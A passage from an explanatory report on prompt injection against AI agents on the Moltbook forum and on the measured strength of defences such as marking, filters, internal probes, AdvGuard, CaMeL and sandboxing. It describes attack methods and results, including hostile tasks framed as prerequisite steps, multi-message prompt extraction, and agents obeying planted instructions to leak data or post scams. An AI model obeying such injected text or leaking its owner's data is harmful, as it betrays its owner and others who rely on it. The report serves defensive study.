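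The Decoder also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5 used an adaptive, automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. But these results come from Anthropic's own browser software, and an OpenClaw agent that uses the same model may lack some of that software's protections.

### Marks and written warnings

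Marking shows the model which text came from outside. The best-known method, Spotlighting, combines markers that separate trusted from untrusted text with instructions for how the model should treat each. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on its original task.

Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and sandwiching when they used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in the competition found 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One successful attack presented the hostile task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request does not help much against this, because the agent already treats the hostile task as part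 of that request.

Owners can also write a warning against injection in the system prompt, or have the agent's program add a reminder to every tool result. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (August 2026), Dong, Liu and colleagues compared both defences with their own detector on especially difficult AgentDojo attacks. The table gives the attack success rates.

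| Model | No defence | Warning in system prompt | Reminder in tool results | Internal detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 38.8% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 31.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 3.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 26.3% | 15.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The warning worked well only on the two largest models. Reminders usually worked better, perhaps because they appear right next to the hostile text. Neither had much effect on harmless tasks. The share that agents completed fell by at most 4.7 percentage points with the warning and 4.3 with the reminders, and on some models it rose. With 291 harmless runs for each combination, changes this small could be due to chance. Dong and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the warning or the reminders in this comparison,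 and adapted attacks could succeed much more often.

### Filters for incoming text

A filter examines outside text before it reaches the agent's model. Most filters are small classifiers trained on examples of injections and harmless text. If the classifier flags a passage, the program removes or blocks it. DataFilter instead uses a language model to rewrite the text without the suspicious parts.

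Ma and colleagues tested several filters on agents running GPT-4o-mini. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time against PIGuard, 7.2% against a filter from the company Protect AI, and 12.6% against DataFilter. After six rounds of revising the attack, the rates rose to 28.0% for PIGuard, 15.4% for Protect AI's filter, and 33.4% for DataFilter. All three filters still helped, since revised attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time on agents without a defence. Nasr and colleagues' better-equipped attacker succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and more than 90% against Protect AI's filter.

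The choice of model can make a filter look better than it is. Without a filter, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any filter would seem to work on that model. PIGuard's rate after revision was also much lower on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 4.6%.

Filters can interfere with ordinary work much more than warnings do. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter reduced agents' completion rate on harmless tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed text that the agents needed. On Moltbook, such filters might remove posts that warn about injections, or harmless instructions for using the forum.

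Filters also protect an agent less when its owner gives it a vague task. Ma and colleagues compared precise requests, such as changing an address to one given in the request, with vague ones, such as doing everything on a to-do list found online. Revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard succeeded 17.3% of the time when the task was fully specified and 54.2% when the outside text determined what to do. An attacker can word a hostile item like an ordinary entry on the list, so that nothing in it alerts the filter. An instruction to browse Moltbook and join in wherever it seems interesting is similarly vague.

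### Detectors inside the model

Some detectors use the model's internal activations instead of the text. Dong and colleagues trained probes, like those Ye and colleagues used to study role confusion, to recognise when the latest tool result contained an injection. The probe produces a score just before the model starts to write. If the score is above a threshold, the program begins the model's private reasoning with a short passage about the danger of injected instructions, and does the same for the next three turns.

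The researchers trained the probes on eight combinations of task, attack and system prompt, then tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models, the probes scored a randomly chosen step with an injection higher than a randomly chosen step without one 93–98% of the time. A model's internal state can therefore reflect an injection even when the model obeys it. Dong and colleagues call this a gap between knowledge and action, and they added the reasoning to try to close it.

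The complete defence lowered the attack success rate to between 0% and 7.0% on the six models in the table, and completion of harmless tasks fell by at most 5.6 percentage points. When the researchers added the passage on every turn without using the probe, completion fell by 10 to 22 points on five of the six models.

Dong and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on two models, and the probes still ranked steps correctly at least 95.6% of the time. But these tests measured only detection, not whether the complete defence would have stopped the attacks. In one test, an automated attacker kept the versions of the attack that misled the agent, but it was not rewarded for keeping the probe's score low. In the other, the hostile text only asked the model not to register the attack internally. An attacker trying to fool both the agent and the probe at once would be a harder test.

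False alarms might also be more common on a forum. On two of the models, the probe's scores most closely tracked whether a tool result contained a directive about how to respond. Many harmless Moltbook posts contain such directives, asking readers to comment or answer a question. However, a false alarm here only makes the model reason more cautiously, whereas a filter might delete the post.

Owners who reach a model such as Claude or GPT over the internet can't see its internal activity, so they can't probe it. They might instead run a probe on a small open model as it reads their agent's transcripts. A probe on Qwen3-8B, tested on transcripts from other models' agents, performed about as well as probes on those models themselves. Companies can also build detectors into their products. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as writing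 that Opus 5's training, together with "prompt injection probes" and Claude Code's Auto Mode, reduces the success rate of prompt injection to about zero.

### Defences against prompt extraction

A defence against injected commands may not stop an agent from disclosing its system prompt, because an attacker can ask for it directly or spread the request over many harmless-looking messages. A written instruction to keep a secret is weak protection, as the Nevan test showed.

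In October 2026, Nayan and colleagues published AdvGuard, which looks for patterns across a conversation. It first scores each message on its own and blocks obvious requests for the system prompt. It then links each new message to the most similar earlier one, so repeated attempts to get the same information form a growing cluster. If a cluster is unusually large and tightly connected, a second classifier labels it as either likely extraction or ordinary follow-up questions. When it detects extraction, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

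The researchers tested AdvGuard and several other defences against two attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The table gives the range of results across both attacks and four models. The last column shows how closely the text the attacker obtained matches the real prompt, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Defence | Exact copy obtained | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
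| Protective instructions before and after each message | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Removing leaked text from replies | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Rewriting the prompt to make it harder to extract | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

PromptKeeper did about as well as AdvGuard. It checks whether an answer depends on the hidden prompt and, if so, replaces that prompt with a dummy and generates a new answer. Unlike AdvGuard, it needs access to the model's replies and some control over how the model generates them. Removing leaked text from replies stopped most exact copies but allowed many partial or reworded disclosures. An owner could use such a filter to stop an agent from posting an API key, but it would be less reliable at stopping the agent from revealing a fact about the owner's health.

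AdvGuard wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages and added an average of 33 milliseconds to each request. In the main tests, it caught at least 91% of hostile messages. But its cluster analysis starts only after 30 related messages, and most of the successful conversations in the Nevan test needed only one message. Until then, AdvGuard relies on the score for each message. That score alone caught at least 95% of hostile messages in one set of tests, but only 69% in another that mixed them into longer conversations.

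Nayan and colleagues used only English messages. In the Nevan campaign, 170 of 300 successful extractions involved another language, so AdvGuard might perform worse against similar attackers. The four models it protected, which included GPT-2, were also small and old.

AdvGuard monitors one user's messages and isn't designed for an agent on Moltbook. Nayan and colleagues exclude attacks that arrive through documents or tools, as forum posts do, and attackers who work together from several accounts. Serpa and colleagues recommend that developers check a model's output with ordinary software. This software could examine a draft comment no matter which account prompted it.

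### One agent and many hostile posts

Even a low success rate can lead to a high risk if an agent reads enough hostile posts. Suppose that each one independently has a 1% chance of success. The chance that the agent resists all 100 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that it follows at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If each attempt had a 0.1% success rate, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be about 10%. An agent reading Moltbook posts at random might see three or four flagged posts a day. At that rate, it would take about a month to see 100, though some would be harmless.

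Real attempts are not independent, so an average success rate of 1% can mean very different risks. If one agent in 100 obeys every attack and the others obey none, only 1% of agents will obey an attack, however many posts they read. If one wording in 100 always works and the others never do, an agent that reads all 100 wordings will obey one. An agent that reads 100 copies of one randomly chosen wording has only a 1% chance of obeying it. Copies are common on Moltbook, as in the injection campaign of January 31.

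Earlier attempts can also affect whether later ones succeed. An attacker can learn from failures, and an agent that obeys one post may save an instruction that leaves the agent easier to mislead again. But an agent can become more suspicious, as Irarrázaval's email agent did.

Results from a few attempts are therefore hard to extend to many. If attempts were independent, Astra's 8.5% risk over 15 attempts would grow to about 45% over 100. The true figure could be lower if a few of Gray Swan's scenarios are easy to attack and the rest are nearly impossible, or higher if attackers adapt to the model.

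### Which defences have faced other agents' messages

Few of these tests used messages from other agents, and none used live posts from Moltbook.

| Defence | Where the hostile text appeared |
|---|---|
| Training to resist injection | Web pages, tool results and a simulated message board for agents |
| Marking | Tool results |
| Written warnings | Tool results, other agents' messages and a simulated forum |
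| Filters | Tool results |
| Internal detectors | Tool results |
| AdvGuard | A user's messages |

Written warnings on other agents' text have had mixed results. The strictest rules in AgentWorm made the worm less successful but didn't stop it, and the privacy instruction in *Got a Secret?* helped GPT-5 far more than GPT-4o.

OpenAI ran the test of a recent model that is closest to this setting. It gave agents a browsing task without an internet connection and stored a simulated message board on the same computer. Messages on the board encouraged agents to disclose private information or approve access they shouldn't grant. At least 97.5% of the agents found the board. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed its instructions.

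OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's 52% is probably higher than its rate in normal use. The messages were also written in advance, so Astra did not face an attacker who could learn from its refusals. The user in the test had not asked the agent to visit the board. An agent on Moltbook has its owner's permission to read and answer posts, so it can't protect itself by staying away.

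## Defences that limit what a misled agent can do

No model or filter stops every injection, so an owner also has to limit what an agent can do if one succeeds. The program around the model can block it from opening a file or sending money, even if a post has persuaded the model to try. A forum agent has to read strangers' posts and answer them in public, so the most useful limit is to keep its owner's private data out of its reach.

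### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can steal data from an agent that has three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content for the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft. Willison doubts that filters are enough, since a persistent attacker will still get past a product that catches 95% of attacks. He notes that companies have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route the data took, but no company does this for owners who combine tools themselves.

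An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook normally has all three capabilities: it reads strangers' posts, writes public comments, and can reach private data in its configuration files and on its owner's computer. Blocking its access to every website except Moltbook would not prevent leaks, because the agent could still post a password in a comment, where a thief could read it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other kinds of harm. It holds that within one session an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. The trifecta covers only theft, while Meta's version also covers an agent that deletes files or makes a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta gives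 the example of an email assistant, and a forum agent has similar options:

| What the owner restricts | Email assistant | Forum agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only emails from trusted senders | It can't read strangers' posts, so it has little reason to be there |
| Sensitive systems and private data | It works in a test environment | It has no access to its owner's files, memories or accounts |
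| Changes and communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Its owner approves every comment |

Meta applies the rule to each session because a new session starts with a fresh context. Running OpenClaw's heartbeat in an isolated session should therefore help, but a hostile instruction saved to MEMORY.md could still carry over.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) praised the rule but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled any two of the properties as safe together. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without access to sensitive systems should be able to act only where nothing important to its user is at stake. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

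### Planning before reading

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a design in which the model that plans an agent's actions never sees untrusted text. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him when a meeting starts:

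1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the channel's messages, extract Bob's address, and send him the time.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages. The planning model doesn't see them.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter records where the address came from and who may read it, then checks the security policies before it sends anything.

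A message telling the agent to forward the whole channel to a stranger would have no effect, because the program contains no such step. A message claiming that Bob has a new address could still mislead the quarantined model, and the policies are meant to catch this. One sample policy forbids direct messages to a recipient whose address comes from an untrusted source. It would stop the attack but also block the legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

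*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the injections in AgentDojo with little loss in task performance. But in a later test, described in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL lowered the rate at which teams of agents completed 112 professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so the researchers had to describe each tool's output format in advance.

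Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that CaMeL's protection can fail when agents work together. They tested three agents, all running CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator included the summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

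Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains text from a tool. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, with 949 attacks on each of the five models:

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

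The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of which crossed from one agent to another in the same way. Most of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, but an adaptive attacker would still have to get past the interpreter, which doesn't depend on recognising hostile wording. Multi-CaMeL also requires every agent to use its two channels. Other agents on a forum belong to strangers, so an owner's agent would have to treat everything they write as data.

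Nikolaou and colleagues add CaMeLoT, which checks the whole plan before any step runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL would detect a missing approval only on reaching that step. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and sends the planning model a description of what to repair. It can also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops.

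### Why conversation is harder

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the owner can foresee, such as telling Bob about a meeting, which takes the same steps whatever the messages contain. For a forum visit, the planning model could write a program that fetches the feed, has the quarantined model choose a post and draft a comment, and publishes the comment. A hostile post could not add a step that opens the owner's files, but it could change the comment, because a reply is supposed to depend on the post. If the post led the quarantined model to draft "PINEAPPLE", the interpreter would publish it as planned. A policy against publishing anything derived from untrusted text would block that comment, but it would also block every genuine reply.

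Conversation also leads to steps that nobody planned, such as looking up a fact to answer a question. The planning model could prepare for many possibilities in advance, as in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. In that approach, the model writes a plan with loops and branches before the agent first sees the screen. A hostile post could still influence which branch the agent takes, but could not add a new one. If the planning model instead wrote a new plan after reading the thread, untrusted text could again influence the plan itself.

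The separation still has some value on a forum. The quarantined model receives only what the program passes to it, so it can't put the owner's calendar into a comment if the program never opens the calendar.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simpler division with two ordinary agents. A reader agent saw incoming emails but could only store a summary, and an actor agent could send emails but saw only the summary. Of 22,899 attacks from a public contest, 649 worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5 mini. Only 2 of the 649 worked after the agents were separated, and none did when the reader also had to put its summary into fixed fields. With the fixed fields but no separation, 92 worked.

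Chance may account for some of the improvement, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had already worked once, and some might have failed on a second try against the same single agent. The attackers had also written them for a different system. About 64% of the summaries still contained some injected content, so an attack written to survive summarising might do better. On a forum, the reader would also need to write comments or pass its drafts to an agent that could publish them.

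### Isolation, accounts and keys

A sandbox is a sealed environment in which an agent's tools run. One stopped AgentWorm in tests by Zhang, Wei and colleagues. According to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a failure that might have affected only one session can compromise the whole machine if there is no sandbox.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that a sandbox can't prevent harm within the permissions it grants. For a forum agent, those permissions have to include posting on Moltbook. The paper describes two hardened versions of OpenClaw. NemoClaw restricts outgoing connections, and IronClaw also keeps passwords and keys outside the tools' environment.

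A poorly configured sandbox may protect very little. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two commercial agent products that IBM researchers attacked in 2025 to test their security. Both products ran their tools in containers, a common kind of sandbox. One container gave access to copies of other customers' code, and the other allowed unrestricted outgoing connections and kept files from earlier sessions.

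Separate accounts limit the damage further. When an agent's users don't all trust each other, OpenClaw advises giving them separate installations and credentials, ideally on separate computers. The same arrangement suits an agent that reads strangers' posts. Its email, model and Moltbook accounts would then give no access to the owner's accounts.

A key that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who later finds it in an old comment, but it doesn't restrain a misled agent that acts while the key still works. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take. A forum agent's key should therefore also have narrow permissions, so that the agent can use it to post on Moltbook but not, for instance, to read the owner's email.

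Making configuration files read-only stops a misled agent from saving a post's instructions permanently in AGENTS.md. The agent can still read and reveal those files, and it can no longer save memories if the owner locks MEMORY.md too. Skill folders need the same protection because, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the software can load a changed skill on the agent's next turn, without a restart.

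### Human approval

Approval works best for rare actions that a person can easily judge, such as a payment. It is less practical for a heartbeat, which runs while the owner is busy or asleep. Meta acknowledges that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background tasks and that users may confirm a warning without thinking.

The person also has to see what they are approving. One product that Eykholt and colleagues tested would repair software after a developer tagged a bug report, and its makers treated the tag as consent to everything the agent then did. But a bug report could contain instructions that the developer's browser did not display. The product also had a list of approved commands, but the testers found ways to run forbidden commands through permitted ones.

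OpenClaw ties each approval to an exact command and the files it uses, and cancels the approval if any of them changes. This stops an attacker from swapping the command after approval, but the owner still has to recognise a harmful one. If the owner can't be reached, OpenClaw refuses by default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) suggests treating an action as suspicious if the agent proposes it right after reading a web page or message, unless the owner asked for it. On a forum, nearly everything an agent does follows something it has read, so a sensible version for Moltbook would allow comments and refuse file changes, payments and installations altogether.

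### What OpenClaw does by default

OpenClaw's default settings mainly control who can contact an agent. OpenClaw's *Security* page calls them conservative, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. These settings don't restrict what the agent can do after it fetches a hostile post. The documentation recommends stricter ones for agents that read untrusted text:

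| Setting | Default | Advice for untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | Run sensitive tools in a sandbox |
| Commands on the owner's computer | Run without approval | Limit them to trusted agents or an approved list |
| Messages between agents | On | Allow only named agents, or switch them off |
| Scheduling new jobs | Not blocked | Block it, because the jobs continue after the conversation ends |

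OpenClaw describes running commands without approval as an intentional choice for a single trusted owner, not a vulnerability. That reasoning fits an agent that takes requests only from its owner, but on Moltbook the agent also reads text from strangers.

Once the owner switches on the sandbox, its standard version has no network access and a read-only system, according to OpenClaw's *Docker backend*. By default, tools in the sandbox can't open the agent's normal workspace. Owners can also choose a permission mode for each session. The strictest mode in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* blocks commands and file changes but still lets the agent read its workspace, which may hold the private data an attacker wants.

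OpenClaw's documentation includes a sample profile for a public agent, with a sandbox and no file or command tools. The profile is a good starting point for a forum agent, but it allows the agent to start other agents and send them messages. The same page advises blocking both for an agent that handles untrusted content.

### A forum agent with nothing to steal

Suppose an owner creates a separate agent for Moltbook on a spare computer. Its persona file contains only what the owner would publish, and it has no USER.md or memories about the owner. Its one tool can read, post, vote and follow on Moltbook. The surrounding program keeps the Moltbook key out of the context, and a separate model account has a monthly spending limit. Now suppose the agent obeys every hostile post it reads:

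| What an attacker wants | What happens |
|---|---|
| The owner's files, passwords or medical history | The agent has none to reveal |
| A malicious skill or command | The agent has no tool to install or run it |
| A permanent change to its instructions | The configuration files are read-only |
| Its system prompt | The agent reveals it, but the owner wrote it to be public |
| Votes and followers | The agent supplies them |
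| A scam or a hostile instruction posted under its name | The agent posts it |
| A large bill for the owner | The cost stops at the spending limit |

An attacker can use a post to instruct the agent what to write, without stealing its Moltbook key. The agent could then promote a fake cryptocurrency or pass an instruction to agents that do have access to their owners' files. Willison's objection to the Rule of Two applies here, since an agent without private data can still do harm, in this case mostly to other people. Limiting how often the agent can post would reduce that harm, as would requiring its owner to approve any comment containing a link or a command.

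This agent also has a drawback for its owner: it knows nothing about them, so it can't write about helping them. The owner could add a few harmless facts to the persona file, but anything in that file may end up in a comment.

The owner's main agent can also undo the separation. If the owner asks it what happened on Moltbook, it may read the forum agent's notes, including hostile text from posts, while it has access to private files. OpenClaw warns that an agent outside the sandbox can read the sessions of one inside it when both run on the same installation. A separate installation prevents this, and the owner can read the forum agent's reports directly instead of passing them to the main agent.

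## What the platform and other agents can stop

Moltbook's operator can stop a hostile post before any agent reads it, while an owner can protect only their own agents. Moltbook has limited how much agents post, tested whether posters are AI, and rewritten the instructions that agents fetch from its site. Activity on the forum changed sharply after several of these measures, but nobody has measured their effect on prompt injection. Other agents can only post warnings, which come too late for an agent that has already acted on the hostile post.

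### Controls that only the operator has

If Moltbook deletes a hostile post, it protects every agent that hasn't yet fetched the post. But agents read new posts quickly. Over the forum's first 40 days, the median wait for a first comment was 55 seconds, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. A moderator who acts on a report an hour later may be too late to protect many readers, and deleting the post doesn't remove a note that an agent has already saved to MEMORY.md. Moltbook could instead check each new post before publishing it. The delay would matter little to agents that visit every half hour.

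The operator also ranks the posts in a feed, and *When Agents Talk* lists ranking among the things that determine which instructions agents encounter. Ranking by votes pushes hostile posts down only if readers vote against them, which agents rarely do. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the ten authors with the most unsafe items had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers recommend giving more weight to downvotes and reports, limiting prolific posters, and using automatic classifiers to select posts for human review. Moltbook flags some material as spam, including 10% of the posts in their collection, but the researchers still found attack instructions among the ordinary posts.

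Posting limits work best against floods. If the two accounts behind the injection campaign of January 31 had been new and limited to three posts each on their first day, they could have published six posts instead of 1,884. To publish that many in a day, the operator would have needed 628 new accounts. How well limits work therefore depends on how hard it is to get more accounts. Registering an account takes a single request to Moltbook's API, but the owner must then confirm it.

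Finally, Moltbook writes the files that agents fetch and follow, so it can change what thousands of agents do on their next visit by editing heartbeat.md. But an attacker's script can ignore the file, so limits written there restrain only cooperative agents. Moltbook's server has to enforce any limit meant to restrain attackers too.

### Six changes to the files

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried to measure what such edits do. They collected 41 archived copies of heartbeat.md, skill.md and rules.md from the Wayback Machine and found six changes between January 30 and March 5, 2026. For each change, they compared forum activity in the seven days before and after, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

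| Date | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | At most 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| February 5 | A visit every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | The share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| February 8 | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most three posts, 20 comments and one new community | First-day actions per new agent fell 88% |
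| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion on the main board | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83% |
| February 25 | Verification challenges, and looser rules on following other agents | Posts per day rose 160%, and the share flagged as spam rose 87% |
| About March 1 | A redesigned heartbeat | Posts per day fell 48% |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. Their example of soft guidance is skill.md, which had long recommended upvoting good posts, though agents rarely did. After the redesigned heartbeat made upvoting an explicit instruction, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

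The distinction is less clear than it sounds. The redesigned heartbeat, which they count as a hard constraint, reduced posting with the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," a request that an agent could ignore. The rule against cryptocurrency promotion was also a sentence in a file, although Moltbook may have enforced it in other ways.

The comment limit, by contrast, seems not to have been enforced on the busiest accounts, although it looks like a hard constraint. Two accounts made 1.91 million contributions in the 40 days. The whole forum had only 1.31 million posts, so at least 600,000 of those contributions were comments. At 100 comments a day each, the two accounts could have written only about 8,000.

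### Why the causes remain uncertain

A before-and-after comparison can't show what would have happened without the new rule. Moltbook was growing and changing so fast in February that activity could have risen or fallen sharply in any week. The six changes also came close together, so the week after one often overlapped with the week before the next.

The 88% fall in new agents' activity is a good example. Their first-day posts hardly changed, falling from 3.78 to 3.57 per agent, which is still above the stated limit of three. Nearly all the decline came from other actions, presumably comments, which fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4. The new limit of 20 comments may have contributed. But commenting collapsed across the forum that week, from a peak of 2.2 million comments in one day to fewer than 10,000 a day on February 11 and 12. The limits didn't apply to established agents, so they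 can't explain why those agents also stopped commenting. The new agents may also have differed from those who joined earlier, since 68,629 joined in the week after the change, compared with 24,478 in the week before.

Cryptocurrency posts fell mostly because posts of every kind fell. Their number on the main board dropped from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the board's posts dropped only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If the share had not changed, the number would still have fallen by about 80%. The earlier week included a surge of up to 148,897 posts a day across the forum, so some decline was likely even without the rule.

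On February 25, Moltbook introduced new challenges and loosened its following rules. The challenges could have reduced spam while the looser rules increased it, and the combined figures would not separate the two effects. The 87% increase also understates the growth in spam, because it measures only the share of posts flagged. The total number of posts also more than doubled, and the number flagged rose from about 1,000 to 4,900 a day.

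Even so, the challenges may have worked better than these figures suggest. A new post was supposed to become public only after its author passed the challenge. Total posts rose by 160%, but the share with verified status fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so the number of verified posts rose by only about 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. Most of the additional posts were still pending. If pending posts were hidden, readers saw only the smaller increase. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues collected pending posts through Moltbook's public API, so agents may have been able to read them there too.

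The 48% fall after the heartbeat was redesigned followed this surge, so part of it could be the surge ending. Posts fell to 17,616 a day, still 45% more than before February 25. The date of the redesign is also uncertain. The researchers place it around March 1, but they divided the data at March 5, the date of the first saved copy. If agents had the new file from March 1, several days of the "before" period came after the change.

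None of these comparisons included a count of injections. If ordinary agents posted half as much after the redesign and attackers kept posting at the same rate, the share of hostile posts would have nearly doubled. The change on February 5 may have increased exposure, because an agent that visits every half hour makes 48 visits a day instead of six.

Moltbook could test whether a file's contents affect how often agents repeat or obey hostile posts. It could give a random half of new agents one version of the file and the other half another, then compare the two groups. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on the live forum because they don't control the files.

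### A test that admits agents

Websites normally use a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle, to keep automated programs out. Moltbook's version is meant to keep people out. An account that submits a post receives a simple arithmetic problem hidden in deliberately garbled text and has to answer it within a short time. A language model can decipher the text faster than a person can.

A person can still pass the test by writing a script that submits their post, sends the puzzle to a language model, and returns the model's answer to Moltbook. Passing shows only that something solved the puzzle in time, not who wrote the post. *When Agents Talk* reports that people can also bypass the test by hand. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, which covers activity up to March 29, still describes Moltbook as neither enforcing nor verifying that its accounts are genuine agents.

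The test may work better against simple programs that keep posting the same text, since they have no model to solve the puzzle. Such programs could have written some of the pending posts, though others may have come from genuine agents whose instructions didn't mention the new step. Posts already had verified and pending statuses in the week before February 25, so Moltbook may have been testing posters before it described the challenge in skill.md.

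Even a perfect test for genuine agents would do little against prompt injection, because an attacker can tell an agent that passes the test to publish a hostile post.

### Warnings from other agents

Agents sometimes warn each other about risky posts. Manik and Wang examined 5,712 comments on Moltbook and used keywords to sort them into endorsements, warnings, hostile replies and everything else. Posts with action-inducing language, which made up 18.4% of their sample, drew a higher share of warnings and slightly fewer endorsements than other posts. Most replies to both kinds of post were neutral. Overall, endorsements were more common than warnings, and hostile replies were rare.

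Manik and Wang see this as social regulation that emerged without human moderators, but their keyword method could also produce this result when agents agree with each other. Suppose an agent posts advice on how to store passwords, and another replies that keeping them in a plain text file is unsafe. The post would count as action-inducing because it contains "how to", and the reply would count as a warning because it contains "unsafe", although the second agent is agreeing with the first. Security advice could produce many such pairs.

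Warnings were also scarce in absolute terms. The sample had 39,026 posts, and at least 85% of them had no comments in the data. The true share without comments is probably lower, because the public archive that Manik and Wang used is missing many comments. Gautam and colleagues found that the full archive to mid-April had saved comments for only 23.8% of the posts that Moltbook listed as having them.

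Whether a warning helps depends on when an agent reads it. Suppose a post tells agents to install a malicious skill. One agent reads the post and installs the skill during the same visit. A minute later, a second agent comments that the skill steals passwords. The comment can't undo the installation, and the first agent will see the comment only if it reopens the thread. It could then still tell its owner, who could remove the skill and change the passwords.

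A third agent that arrives later is in a better position if it reads the warning before it acts. But a feed can give an agent the post without its comments, and the API returns only about 100 comments per request, so the warning may be missing from what the agent retrieves of a long thread. Votes are unlikely to bring the warning to the top, since 97.3% of comments receive no upvotes.

The agent also has no good reason to trust a warning more than the post, since both come from strangers. An attacker could use a second account to write that the skill is safe, or post a false warning that tells agents to switch off a real safeguard. A warning that quotes the hostile instruction in full may also expose more agents to it. An agent is safest treating a warning as a reason to do nothing, because it loses very little by ignoring a harmless post.

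Manik and Wang had no data on whether any agent carried out an instruction, so their study can't show that warnings prevented harm. A laboratory test could compare how often agents obey the same post with and without a warning below it.

### What Meta has changed

When Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, a spokesperson praised its "always-on directory" for connecting agents and promised "secure agentic experiences", according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). The measures that followed within a week were mainly about accounts and legal responsibility.

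Moltbook cancelled every agent's key. To get a new one, owners had to accept new terms and complete human verification, according to a post on X that Michael Tsai reproduced on his blog in *Meta Acquires Moltbook* (2026). Claw Times dates these changes to March 16. The reset made any stolen key useless and disconnected agents that their owners had abandoned. The February puzzle was meant to keep people from posting, while the new check requires a person behind each agent. This could make it harder for one attacker to run hundreds of accounts, but a verified owner can still publish an injection.

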